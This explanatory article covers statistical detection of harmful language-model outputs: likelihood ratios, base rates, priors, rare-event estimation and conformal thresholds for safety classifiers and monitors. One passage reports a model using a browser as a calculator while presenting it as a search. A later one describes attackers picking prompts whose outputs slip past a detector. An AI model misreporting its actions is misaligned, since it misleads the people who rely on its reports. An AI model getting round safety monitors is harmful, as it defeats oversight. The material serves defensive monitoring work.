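# Detecting harmful or anomalous language model outputs by likelihood and density

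## What is being detected, and the terms needed

Likelihood-based and density-based detection is a family of statistical methods for finding harmful or abnormal text among a language model's outputs. A detector computes how probable an output is under a model of acceptable text, a model of unacceptable text, or both, and flags the output when the resulting score passes a fixed limit, called the threshold. The methods come from the older field of anomaly detection. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces that field's first formal definitions to the nineteenth century and lists uses such as detecting bank fraud, network intrusion and industrial faults. Language models are a natural fit for these methods because they already compute the probability of text. However, rare text is not necessarily harmful, so the methods' usefulness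 for finding harm depends largely on how closely the two are related.

### How a language model gives a text a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are mostly whole words or pieces of rarer words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software generates text by drawing one token from that distribution, adding it to the end and repeating. The same numbers can score a text that already exists. Take the probability that the model gave to each token at the point where it occurred, and multiply:

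$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Any error lies in the model's estimates of the separate factors.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, build a toy model from three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The model predicts each word from only the previous word, and each word counts as one token. Two of the three sentences begin with "I", so "I" has a probability of 2/3 as the first token. "Am" follows "I" in two cases out of three, so its probability is also 2/3. "Sam" follows "am" in one case out of two, and a sentence ends after "Sam" in one case out of two, so each has a probability of 1/2. The probability of the complete text "I am Sam" is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9, or about 0.11. In natural logarithms,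 the product becomes the sum −0.41 − 0.41 − 0.69 − 0.69 = −2.20.

Software adds log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities because the products shrink so fast. A model of restaurant queries gives even Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, "I want English food", a probability of only 0.000031, and an answer of several hundred tokens can have a probability too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number. Longer texts also score lower merely because they are longer, and perplexity, a per-token average, is used partly to correct for that.

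The last factor in the example, the probability of stopping, makes the model a single distribution over texts of all lengths. Without an end symbol, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model would define a separate distribution for each length, so the probabilities of all one-word texts would sum to one, those of all two-word texts would also sum to one, and so on. Most papers write down only the product of next-token probabilities. They presumably assume a single distribution over all finite strings, an assumption that *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) spells out. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a complete string from its prefix probability, which is the probability that a text begins with that string, whether or not it continues. In the toy model, "I am Sam" has a prefix probability of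 2/9, twice its probability as a complete text. A detector that scores half-written answers uses prefix probabilities.

In a chatbot, all of these quantities also depend on the prompt. Ruff and colleagues call an observation that is abnormal only in a particular context a contextual anomaly. They give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which would be strange in the Amazon but normal in Antarctica. Similarly, a page of legal boilerplate is an odd reply to a request for a limerick.

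### Vectors and densities

Many detectors score a vector instead of the tokens. An embedding is a vector that represents a text. One common source is an encoder, which outputs a vector for each token (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026); averaging these gives one vector for the whole text. An activation is a vector computed inside a language model, at a given layer and position, while the model processes text. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a safety classifier built on a small language model, the final-layer activation at each position has 1,024 numbers.

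A model can assign a probability to a text because texts are discrete. Vectors of real numbers are continuous, and under a smooth distribution every single point has probability zero, so a model of vectors gives a density instead, meaning probability per unit of volume around the point. Densities can exceed 1. The standard bell curve has a density of about 0.40 at its peak, and roughly 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Narrowing the curve to a tenth of its width raises the peak density to about 4, while the total probability stays at 1. Density therefore depends on the units of measurement, and one has to multiply it by a volume to get a probability. With many dimensions, most of the probability can lie well away from the densest point, in a region called the typical set.

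### Likelihood and posterior probability

The likelihood of an output $x$ is the probability, or density, that a given distribution assigns to it. For the distribution of harmful outputs, this is $p(x \mid \text{harmful})$, which is how often a random harmful output would be exactly $x$. A moderator instead wants the posterior probability $P(\text{harmful} \mid x)$, which is how likely $x$ is to be harmful given that it has appeared.

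An output's likelihood under the harmful distribution and its posterior probability of harm can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Any 300-token answer has a tiny likelihood under every distribution, including the one that produced it, because so many other answers were possible. A harmful tutorial might have a likelihood of $10^{-200}$ under the harmful distribution and a posterior probability of harm of 0.99. Calculating the posterior requires the likelihood ratio (the output's likelihood under the harmful distribution divided by its likelihood under the benign one) and the prior, or base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are harmful. The ideal decision rule compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. In practice, people mostly use the ratio's logarithm, called the log-likelihood ratio.

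### Where the two distributions come from

The benign distribution is the probability distribution of acceptable outputs, and the harmful distribution is that of unacceptable ones. Both depend on a written policy that defines what is acceptable. People label examples under that policy, and a detector's estimates of both distributions depend on those examples.

*HaloGuard 2.0* is a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. Its input begins with a detailed policy, made up of a one-paragraph definition and a list of 27 categories. Under this policy, refusals, caveats and academic or defensive framing are safe, but operational uplift, meaning practical help towards a harmful act, is unsafe even when it follows a refusal. The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third label, "controversial", for borderline text.

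A written policy still leaves room for judgement. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave two people the same 1,050 pairs of prompt and response and asked whether each response complied with a malicious intent. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed on more than 92% of the pairs, but most pairs were plainly harmless. The first person's harmful set was more than 50% larger than the second's, so a harmful distribution fitted to one set would differ from one fitted to the other.

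The benign distribution also depends on who uses the system and for what. Acceptable outputs from a coding assistant look very different from those of a poetry site, and either can change over time.

### Unusual and harmful

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point in a low-probability region under a "law of normal behavior". Formally, the anomalies are all $x$ with $p^+(x) \le \tau$, where $p^+$ is the density of normal data and $\tau$ is a threshold. Harm is not part of the definition, and their list of words that people use for anomalies includes both "malicious" and "simply strange".

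Crossing the two properties gives four cases:

- An explanation of how to soften onions is ordinary and benign.
- A poem in Faroese, on a service where nearly everyone writes English, is unusual and benign.
- A block of half-legible characters that works as an attack on another program is unusual and harmful.
- A polite, well-punctuated guide to getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, which is the example Mishra and colleagues use, is harmful and looks like any other set of router instructions.

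A detector that flags whatever is improbable under a model of benign text will handle the onions and the garbled attack correctly. It will probably flag the Faroese poem. It may well pass the Wi-Fi guide, because a real model is fitted to a finite sample of benign text and extrapolates from ordinary router instructions, which the guide closely resembles token by token. With a perfect benign distribution, the detector should catch the guide, since that distribution would give almost no probability to text that the policy forbids.

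This problem also arises in anomaly detection. Ruff and colleagues separate low-level anomalies, such as typing errors in words, from semantic ones, such as a review posted under the wrong product. Their example of a semantic anomaly in images is a dog among cats. If its fur has the right colour and texture, the dog can be closer to some cat, pixel for pixel, than cat breeds are to each other. The Wi-Fi guide is a semantic anomaly of this kind. The poem is more like the LaPerm, a rare cat breed that they give as an example of an outlier, which is an improbable member of the normal distribution. They treat outliers and anomalies alike because the same methods find both. That makes sense for a survey of methods, but a moderator wants to allow outliers such as the poem.

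A related term, out-of-distribution (OOD), describes anything drawn from a distribution other than the reference one. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers often use these four terms interchangeably, although the fields differ in what labels they assume and how they test. The term OOD also describes only where a text came from, not whether it is harmful.

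### Three designs

A one-class detector models only benign text and flags what departs from it. People usually choose this approach because anomalies are rare, often unlabelled, and so varied that no sample covers them all. The detector has no information about harm except that harm is absent from the benign data. Training an ordinary classifier on the benign examples alone doesn't work because, as Salehi and colleagues point out, it can reach a perfect training score by giving everything the same label. One-class detectors therefore rely on a density, a distance or something similar.

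A generative classifier uses one model of benign text and one of harmful text. It computes the likelihood of the output under each model and combines these likelihoods with the prior probability of harm. This method requires harmful examples, and both models must be good enough that the difference between their likelihoods reflects harm and not some accident of training.

The remaining design, a discriminative classifier, learns from labelled text to estimate the probability of the label directly, without computing the likelihoods. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the classifier multiplies each feature of the text by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score $z$, which is the logarithm of the odds. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts this score into a probability. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a film review with $z =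 0.833$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The classifier does not estimate how common or rare the text is.

The term "generative classifier" has two meanings. *HaloGuard 2.0* applies it to its predecessor because that guard writes out its verdict as text. In the statistical sense, such a guard is discriminative, because it estimates a label given a text and not the probability of the text given a label.

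### Where a detector can look

The earliest check can be run on the prompt, before the model produces any output. This takes little compute, but it measures the user's request rather than the model's response. Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts to seven models. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% led at least one model to give a harmful response.

A check on the finished output can use the whole text, but by then the system has already used the compute to generate it. Streaming detectors score the output as it is generated. *HaloGuard 2.0* applies a small linear classifier to the activation at each position. Each activation depends only on the prompt and the tokens up to that point, so one run of the guard over the text gives a verdict on every prefix. In *PGuard* (2026), the same computation assesses the text so far and predicts the next token, and the developers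 calibrate separate thresholds for queries and responses.

A detector can also work on the activations of the model generating the text. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) observes that reusing these activations takes little extra computation because the model has already produced them, whereas getting activations from a separate model requires another run over the text. Text-level guards transfer more easily from one model to another, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes, but they cannot use the internal states that precede the output. All three designs can work on activations, though "modelling benign outputs" then means fitting a density to vectors.

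### Measuring errors

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful, and flags 78 of them. Harmful is the positive class.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Benign | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful outputs flagged, 40/50 or 80%. Language researchers often call it recall (Hockenmaier, *CS447 Natural Language Processing*). The false positive rate is the share of benign outputs flagged, 38/950 or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, 40/78 or about 51%. A detector that flags only one benign output in 25 can still be wrong about nearly half of what it flags, because benign outputs far outnumber harmful ones.

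All three numbers are calculated at a single threshold, while the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random harmful output scores higher than a random benign one. *In or Out?* (2023) counts ties as half. If two harmful outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful output scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that benign outputs tend to score higher than harmful ones. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) considers it an advantage that class imbalance does not affect the AUROC. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not guarantee good precision when harmful outputs are rare.

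FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that correctly identifies 95% of the positive class, but papers differ on which class is positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* treats out-of-distribution examples as positive, while *In or Out?* and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treat in-distribution examples as positive. Swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes what FPR@95 measures. If harmful outputs are the positive class, an FPR@95 of 20% means that the detector flags 20% of benign outputs when it catches 95% of harmful ones. If benign outputs are the positive class, it means that the detector misses 20% of harmful outputs when it passes 95% of benign ones.

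## Priors, costs and thresholds

Whether to flag an output depends on its likelihood ratio, how common harmful outputs are, and how serious each kind of mistake is. The last two matter even if the detector has both distributions exactly and so can compute the ratio for any output.

### From the likelihood ratio to a decision

Write $\pi$ for the prior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each class:

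$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x)}, \qquad P(\text{benign} \mid x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\, p(x \mid \text{benign})}{p(x)}$$

The denominator $p(x)$ is the overall probability of the output, and it is the same in both expressions. Dividing one by the other removes it and leaves the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{benign} \mid x)} = L(x) \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}, \qquad L(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x \mid \text{benign})}$$

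The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. If 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 9,999. If an output is 100 times more likely under the harmful distribution than under the benign one, its posterior odds of harm are about 1 to 100, so it is about 99% likely to be benign.

Now let $c_{\text{FA}}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss. Flagging $x$ costs $c_{\text{FA}} \times P(\text{benign} \mid x)$ on average, and passing it costs $c_{\text{miss}} \times P(\text{harmful} \mid x)$. Flagging is cheaper when

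$$L(x) > \frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{miss}}} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful and misses and false alarms have equal costs, the threshold on the likelihood ratio is 9,999. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 10, and an output exactly at the threshold has only a 0.1% chance of being harmful. On the natural-log scale, the threshold falls from 9.2 to 2.3. Changing the prior or the costs shifts the log threshold by a constant and leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged.

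### The base-rate problem

If a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% screens a million outputs, 100 of them harmful, it catches 95 harmful outputs and also flags 9,999 benign ones. Its precision is therefore 95/10,094, or about 0.94%. The table shows the effect of lowering the false positive rate while the true positive rate stays at 95%. The last two columns give the total cost of all errors, counting each false alarm as 1 unit.

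| False positive rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | n/a | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% | 10,004 | 14,999 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 1,005 | 6,000 |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 50% | 100 | 5,095 |

Reaching 50% precision requires a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one flag per 10,500 benign outputs. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A flag's likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the ratio is 95, but 50% precision requires 9,999.

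A detector with low precision can still be useful if misses cost much more than false alarms. If a miss costs 1,000 units and a false alarm costs 1, the detector with 0.94% precision cuts the total cost from 100,000 to about 15,000. If the two errors cost the same, using it makes the total cost 100 times higher than having no detector.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on what happens after the flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, which takes very little compute, scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. On a month of production traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. A low threshold makes sense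 for the probe because a false alarm at that stage only triggers one extra run of the larger classifier, whereas a false alarm by the whole system denies a user their answer.

The 0.05% is a flag rate, which counts correct and incorrect flags together. It still limits precision. At 500 flags per million queries, at most 20% of the flags could be correct if 100 of the million queries were harmful, and at most 0.2% if only one were.

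### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

It is hard to say how many wrongly refused chemistry questions are as bad as one weapons recipe. A common way round this is to fix the highest false positive rate that users will tolerate, call it $\alpha$, and catch as much harm as possible within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found the best rule in work that they published in 1933. Among all rules with a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$, none has a higher true positive rate than the rule that flags every output with $L(x) > k$, where $k$ is the value that makes the false positive rate exactly $\alpha$. (If ties make that impossible, the rule flags outputs with $L(x) = k$ at random, at whatever rate uses up the remainder.)

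The proof is easier to follow if one treats $\alpha$ as a budget for false positives. Flagging an output $x$ uses $p(x \mid \text{benign})$ of the budget and adds $p(x \mid \text{harmful})$ to the detection rate, so $L(x)$ is the detection gained per unit of budget used. The best rule flags the outputs with the highest ratio first and continues until the budget is used up.

More formally, let $A$ be the set of outputs that the ratio rule flags and $R$ the set that some rival rule flags within the same budget. Outputs in both sets contribute equally to both rules, so only the differences matter. Every output in $A$ but not $R$ has a ratio above $k$, and every output in $R$ but not $A$ has a ratio of at most $k$. The rival spends no more than $\alpha$ in total, so the benign probability of $R \setminus A$ cannot exceed that of $A \setminus R$. Writing $H$ and $B$ for probability under the harmful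 and benign distributions,

$$H(A \setminus R) \;\ge\; k\,B(A \setminus R) \;\ge\; k\,B(R \setminus A) \;\ge\; H(R \setminus A)$$

The ratio rule therefore catches at least as much harm as the rival rule. This argument doesn't depend on the prior or the costs, which matter only for choosing $k$.

The lemma assumes a single harmful distribution, whereas a moderation policy covers many kinds of harm, such as harassment, malware and self-harm advice. In a simple example, a score follows the standard bell curve for benign text, harassment shifts the curve up by 2, and malware shifts it down by 2. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best rule against harassment flags scores above 2.33. It catches 37% of harassment but fewer than 1 in 100,000 malware outputs. The best rule against malware flags scores below −2.33, and its catch rates are reversed. Flagging scores above 2.58 or below −2.58 gives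 the same false positive rate and catches 28% of each. Statisticians call a rule that is best against every alternative "uniformly most powerful". No such rule exists in this example, but one would if every kind of harm shifted the score in the same direction.

Mixing the separate harmful distributions, each weighted by its share of all harmful outputs, gives a single harmful distribution again. The lemma then applies, but the best rule depends on the weights, and a kind of harm that nobody thought of gets a weight of zero. One-class detectors don't need a list of harms. They flag outputs that have low probability under the benign distribution. This is equivalent to the ratio rule if harmful outputs are spread evenly over all possible outputs, because $L(x)$ is then a constant divided by $p(x \mid \text{benign})$. But most actual harmful text is fluent prose or working code, so it is far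 from evenly spread.

### Where a prior comes from

The direct way to estimate a prior is to audit a random sample of outputs by labeling them and counting the harmful ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such an audit of ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI. Per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, it found 3.7 self-harm violations, 15.9 cases of help with violent wrongdoing, 39.0 of hate and 110.2 of disallowed sexual content. The rate of 1 in 10,000 in the example above, or 10 per 100,000, is therefore realistic for a single category. The audit excluded business accounts, the API, the Codex coding tool and anyone who had opted out of data use, so a prior for a coding service would need a separate audit.

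These numbers are less exact than they look. The GPT-5.4 sample had about 700,000 conversations, so a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is roughly 26 cases, and counting error alone gives a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. The labels also came from another language model acting as a grader, so the base-rate problem affects the audit as much as the detector. If the grader wrongly marked just 1 benign response in 50,000 as a self-harm violation, its mistakes would account for more than half of the measured rate.

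The rate for hate also changed between models, rising from 11.4 per 100,000 under GPT-5 to 38.0 under GPT-5.1, then falling to 17.8 under GPT-5.2 and rising to 39.0 under GPT-5.4. Rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that.

To get a prior before release, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next response, and graded the results. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the rates later measured. The worst, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for how often the model used the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Reusing the previous model's rate was a strong baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat it in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average, but it won in 8 of the 11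 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, which is where a new prior is most needed.

Random sampling can also miss rare failures. One that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The OpenAI team assumed that its audit would notice any new misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A misbehaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The team could therefore rule out new misbehaviours above that rate with some confidence, but could say little about rarer ones.

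### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs than it would take to see the event. One approach is importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the real distribution $p$, one draws them from another distribution $q$ that makes the event common, and then corrects for the swap:

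$$P_{p}(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{event occurs on } x\}\right]$$

If half of the draws from $q$ trigger the event, and each of those inputs is 500,000 times more likely under $q$ than under $p$, the estimate is 0.5 × 1/500,000, or one in a million. A few hundred runs are enough to get it.

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a particular token is a model's top prediction on randomly generated inputs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, measured over about 4.3 billion runs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs. One version of importance sampling used gradients to reweight each input token separately. Another took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, and did better on the larger models.

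Wu and Hilton also tried two methods that don't require finding a triggering input. These fit a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and extrapolate into its tail. The better one splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different runs, which turns $n$ real samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than both, but it fails when nobody can find an input that causes the event, so Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to work out.

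These experiments are far from moderation because they used tiny models, strings of independently drawn tokens as inputs, and single tokens as outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) brings importance sampling closer to the practical problem. For a given prompt, it alters the model's activations to make a version that produces harmful answers more readily, then reweights those answers by how likely the original model was to give them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead samples adaptively in activation space, and emphasizes the difference between finding one failure and estimating its probability.

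*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates across prompts. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The prior is the average elicitation probability over all prompts, so a few dangerous prompts can make up most of it. Small probabilities also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

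The method estimates how the worst prompt's elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above $\psi$ is close to a straight line in the extreme tail. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores and extends it. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the worst prompt's $-\log p$ by the same factor. As an invented example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has $-\log p = 10$, a probability of about 0.00005, and the worst in 1,000 has $-\log p = 8$, about 0.0003. The factor is 0.8, so the forecast for the worst in 100,000 is $8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 5.12$, a probability of about 0.006.

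Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A developer could use forecasts this accurate to decide whether to worry, but not to set a threshold. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, but real harmful answers can take many forms.

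### When the deployed prior differs from the training prior

Developers usually train classifiers on data with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains. The scores then reflect the training prior. Dividing out the old prior odds and multiplying in the new ones fixes this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

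Suppose half of the training data was harmful and the classifier gives an output a 0.99 probability of being harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 outputs in deployment is harmful, correcting for this prior reduces the odds to 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. An output needs a raw score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

The correction is valid only if the prior has changed and the distributions of harmful and harmless outputs have not. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and contrasts it with covariate shift, in which the mix of texts changes but the probability that any one text is harmful stays the same. The raw scores must also be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the outputs that score 0.7 in the training mix are harmful.

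If the new prior is unknown, one can estimate it from unlabelled traffic. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, study a method from 2002 that starts with the training prior, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new prior, and repeats until the estimate settles. They prove that the likelihood it maximizes has no false peaks where it could get stuck. In their experiments with image classifiers, the method outperformed the alternatives once the scores were well calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that convergence to the true prior requires complete calibration. This condition is hard to meet when harm is rare, because overestimating the probability of harm for benign outputs by an average of 0.01 percentage points roughly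 doubles an estimated prior of 1 in 10,000.

A simpler estimate uses the detector's known error rates. The share of outputs flagged equals the true positive rate times $\pi$ plus the false positive rate times $1-\pi$, and one can solve this equation for $\pi$. For the detector in the worked example, a flag rate of 1.0094% gives the correct value of 1 in 10,000. But if the false positive rate has risen unnoticed from 1% to 1.02%, the estimate is about 3 in 10,000. For harms this rare, labelling a random sample is probably safer than either shortcut.

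Attackers make priors and thresholds less stable because an input that almost never occurs by chance becomes common once someone looks for it. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to care about rare failures. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe and found one serious weakness. How often prompts that exploit such a weakness appear in real traffic depends on how many people copy them.

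Suppose an attacker adds 900 harmful outputs to the million in the worked example, raising the prior tenfold. If the detector still caught 95% of harmful outputs, its precision would rise to 8.7%. But the attacker presumably chose a prompt whose outputs get past the detector. If all 900 do, the true positive rate falls to 9.5% and the precision stays at 0.94%. The correction formula no longer applies because the harmful distribution has changed along with the prior. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their forecasts, which assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

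### Setting a threshold from benign scores

In practice nobody has the exact likelihood ratio, so a threshold of 9,999 on a detector's score may mean very little. The usual alternative requires only a set of benign outputs. The detector scores them, and the threshold is the score that the desired share of them exceeds. For a false positive rate of 1%, that is the 99th percentile.

Conformal calibration is a version of this with an exact guarantee. Take $n$ benign outputs that played no part in training the detector, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. In the standard formula, which *ConfHit* (2026) sets out, a new output gets a p-value based on its rank. For scores that rise with suspicion, this is

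$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector flags $x$ when $p(x) \le \alpha$. With 999 calibration outputs and $\alpha = 1\%$, it flags a new output if at most nine of the 999 score at least as high. It flags a benign output with probability at most $\alpha$ if the new output and the calibration outputs are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) adds that, without ties, this false-positive probability is at most $1/(n+1)$ below $\alpha$.

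The guarantee limits false alarms for any score, even a random number, so it doesn't measure how much harm the detector catches. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 999 outputs and a target of 1%, the true false positive rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that all p-values from one calibration set depend on each other, so an unlucky set affects every later decision in the same direction. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) offers a stricter alternative, an upper bound on the false positive rate that holds with high probability for every threshold at once.

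Exchangeability is hard to achieve with live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. On production traffic, two of the systems calibrated this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. Part of the gap may come from different amounts of harmful content, since the rates on both datasets include correct flags as well as false ones. In this case users got fewer refusals than intended, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

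An average false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the same defence, reports a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder one. A threshold with an acceptable average rate could therefore make a service nearly unusable for a working chemist. Setting different thresholds for different kinds of text may help.

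Setting and verifying a very low false positive rate takes a lot of data. The smallest p-value that $n$ calibration outputs can produce is $1/(n+1)$, so setting a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.0095% requires more than 10,500 of them. Verifying the rate requires more outputs. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of no false alarms in $m$ benign outputs is $(1-r)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives $r \approx 3/m$, so it takes about 30,000 benign outputs with no false alarms to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If there is one false alarm, it takes about 47,000.

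Smaller tests give less precise estimates of the false positive rate. In *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026), a watermark detector with a target false positive rate of 0.1% flagged four of 5,000 unmarked texts, a rate of 0.080% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.022% to 0.205%.

The 30,000 outputs must also be benign. At a prior of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of traffic this size would contain about three harmful outputs, and a good detector would flag them. People therefore have to read everything the detector flags during the test, or they will count correct detections as false positives.

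### Why a high AUROC can mislead

The AUROC equals the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. The false positive rates that matter here, below about 0.01%, make up a ten-thousandth of that range, so they have almost no effect on the average.

Suppose that detector A ranks every harmful output below 2% of benign outputs and above the rest. Its AUROC is 0.98. Detector B ranks 90% of harmful outputs above all benign ones but cannot distinguish the remaining 10% from benign text, so its AUROC is 0.95. Among the million outputs in the worked example, a reviewer working down A's list would read nearly 20,000 benign outputs before reaching a harmful one, while the first 90 outputs on B's list would all be harmful.

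The problem also arises with less contrived detectors. If benign and harmful scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 83% of harmful outputs at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 33% at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

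## Why histogram estimates fail in high dimensions

A histogram classifier is the most direct way to estimate a likelihood ratio. It divides the space of possible outputs into cells, counts the benign and harmful training examples in each cell, and uses the counts in place of the two unknown distributions. This works well when a single number describes each output. But an embedding has hundreds of numbers, and a grid over that many dimensions has so many cells that nearly all are empty.

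### A classifier built from counts

In an invented example, the only feature is the share of an output's sentences that give the reader an instruction. The training data has 10,000 benign and 1,000 harmful outputs. A histogram divides the range from 0 to 1 into five bins and counts the examples of each class in each bin. Each count divided by its class total estimates the probability that an output of that class falls in the bin. Dividing the harmful probability by the benign one gives the likelihood ratio for that bin.

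| Share of instructions | Benign count | Harmful count | Benign share | Harmful share | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 6,000 | 50 | 60% | 5% | 0.08 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 2,500 | 100 | 25% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 1,000 | 200 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 400 | 300 | 4% | 30% | 7.5 |
| 0.8–1 | 100 | 350 | 1% | 35% | 35 |

A density estimate would also divide each share by the bin width, but the width is the same for both classes, so it cancels.

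In the earlier example, 1 in 10,000 outputs was harmful and a miss was treated as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold on the ratio was 9.999. At that threshold, the classifier flags only the top bin, which catches 35% of harmful outputs at a false positive rate of 1%. If misses and false alarms were treated as equally bad, it would flag nothing.

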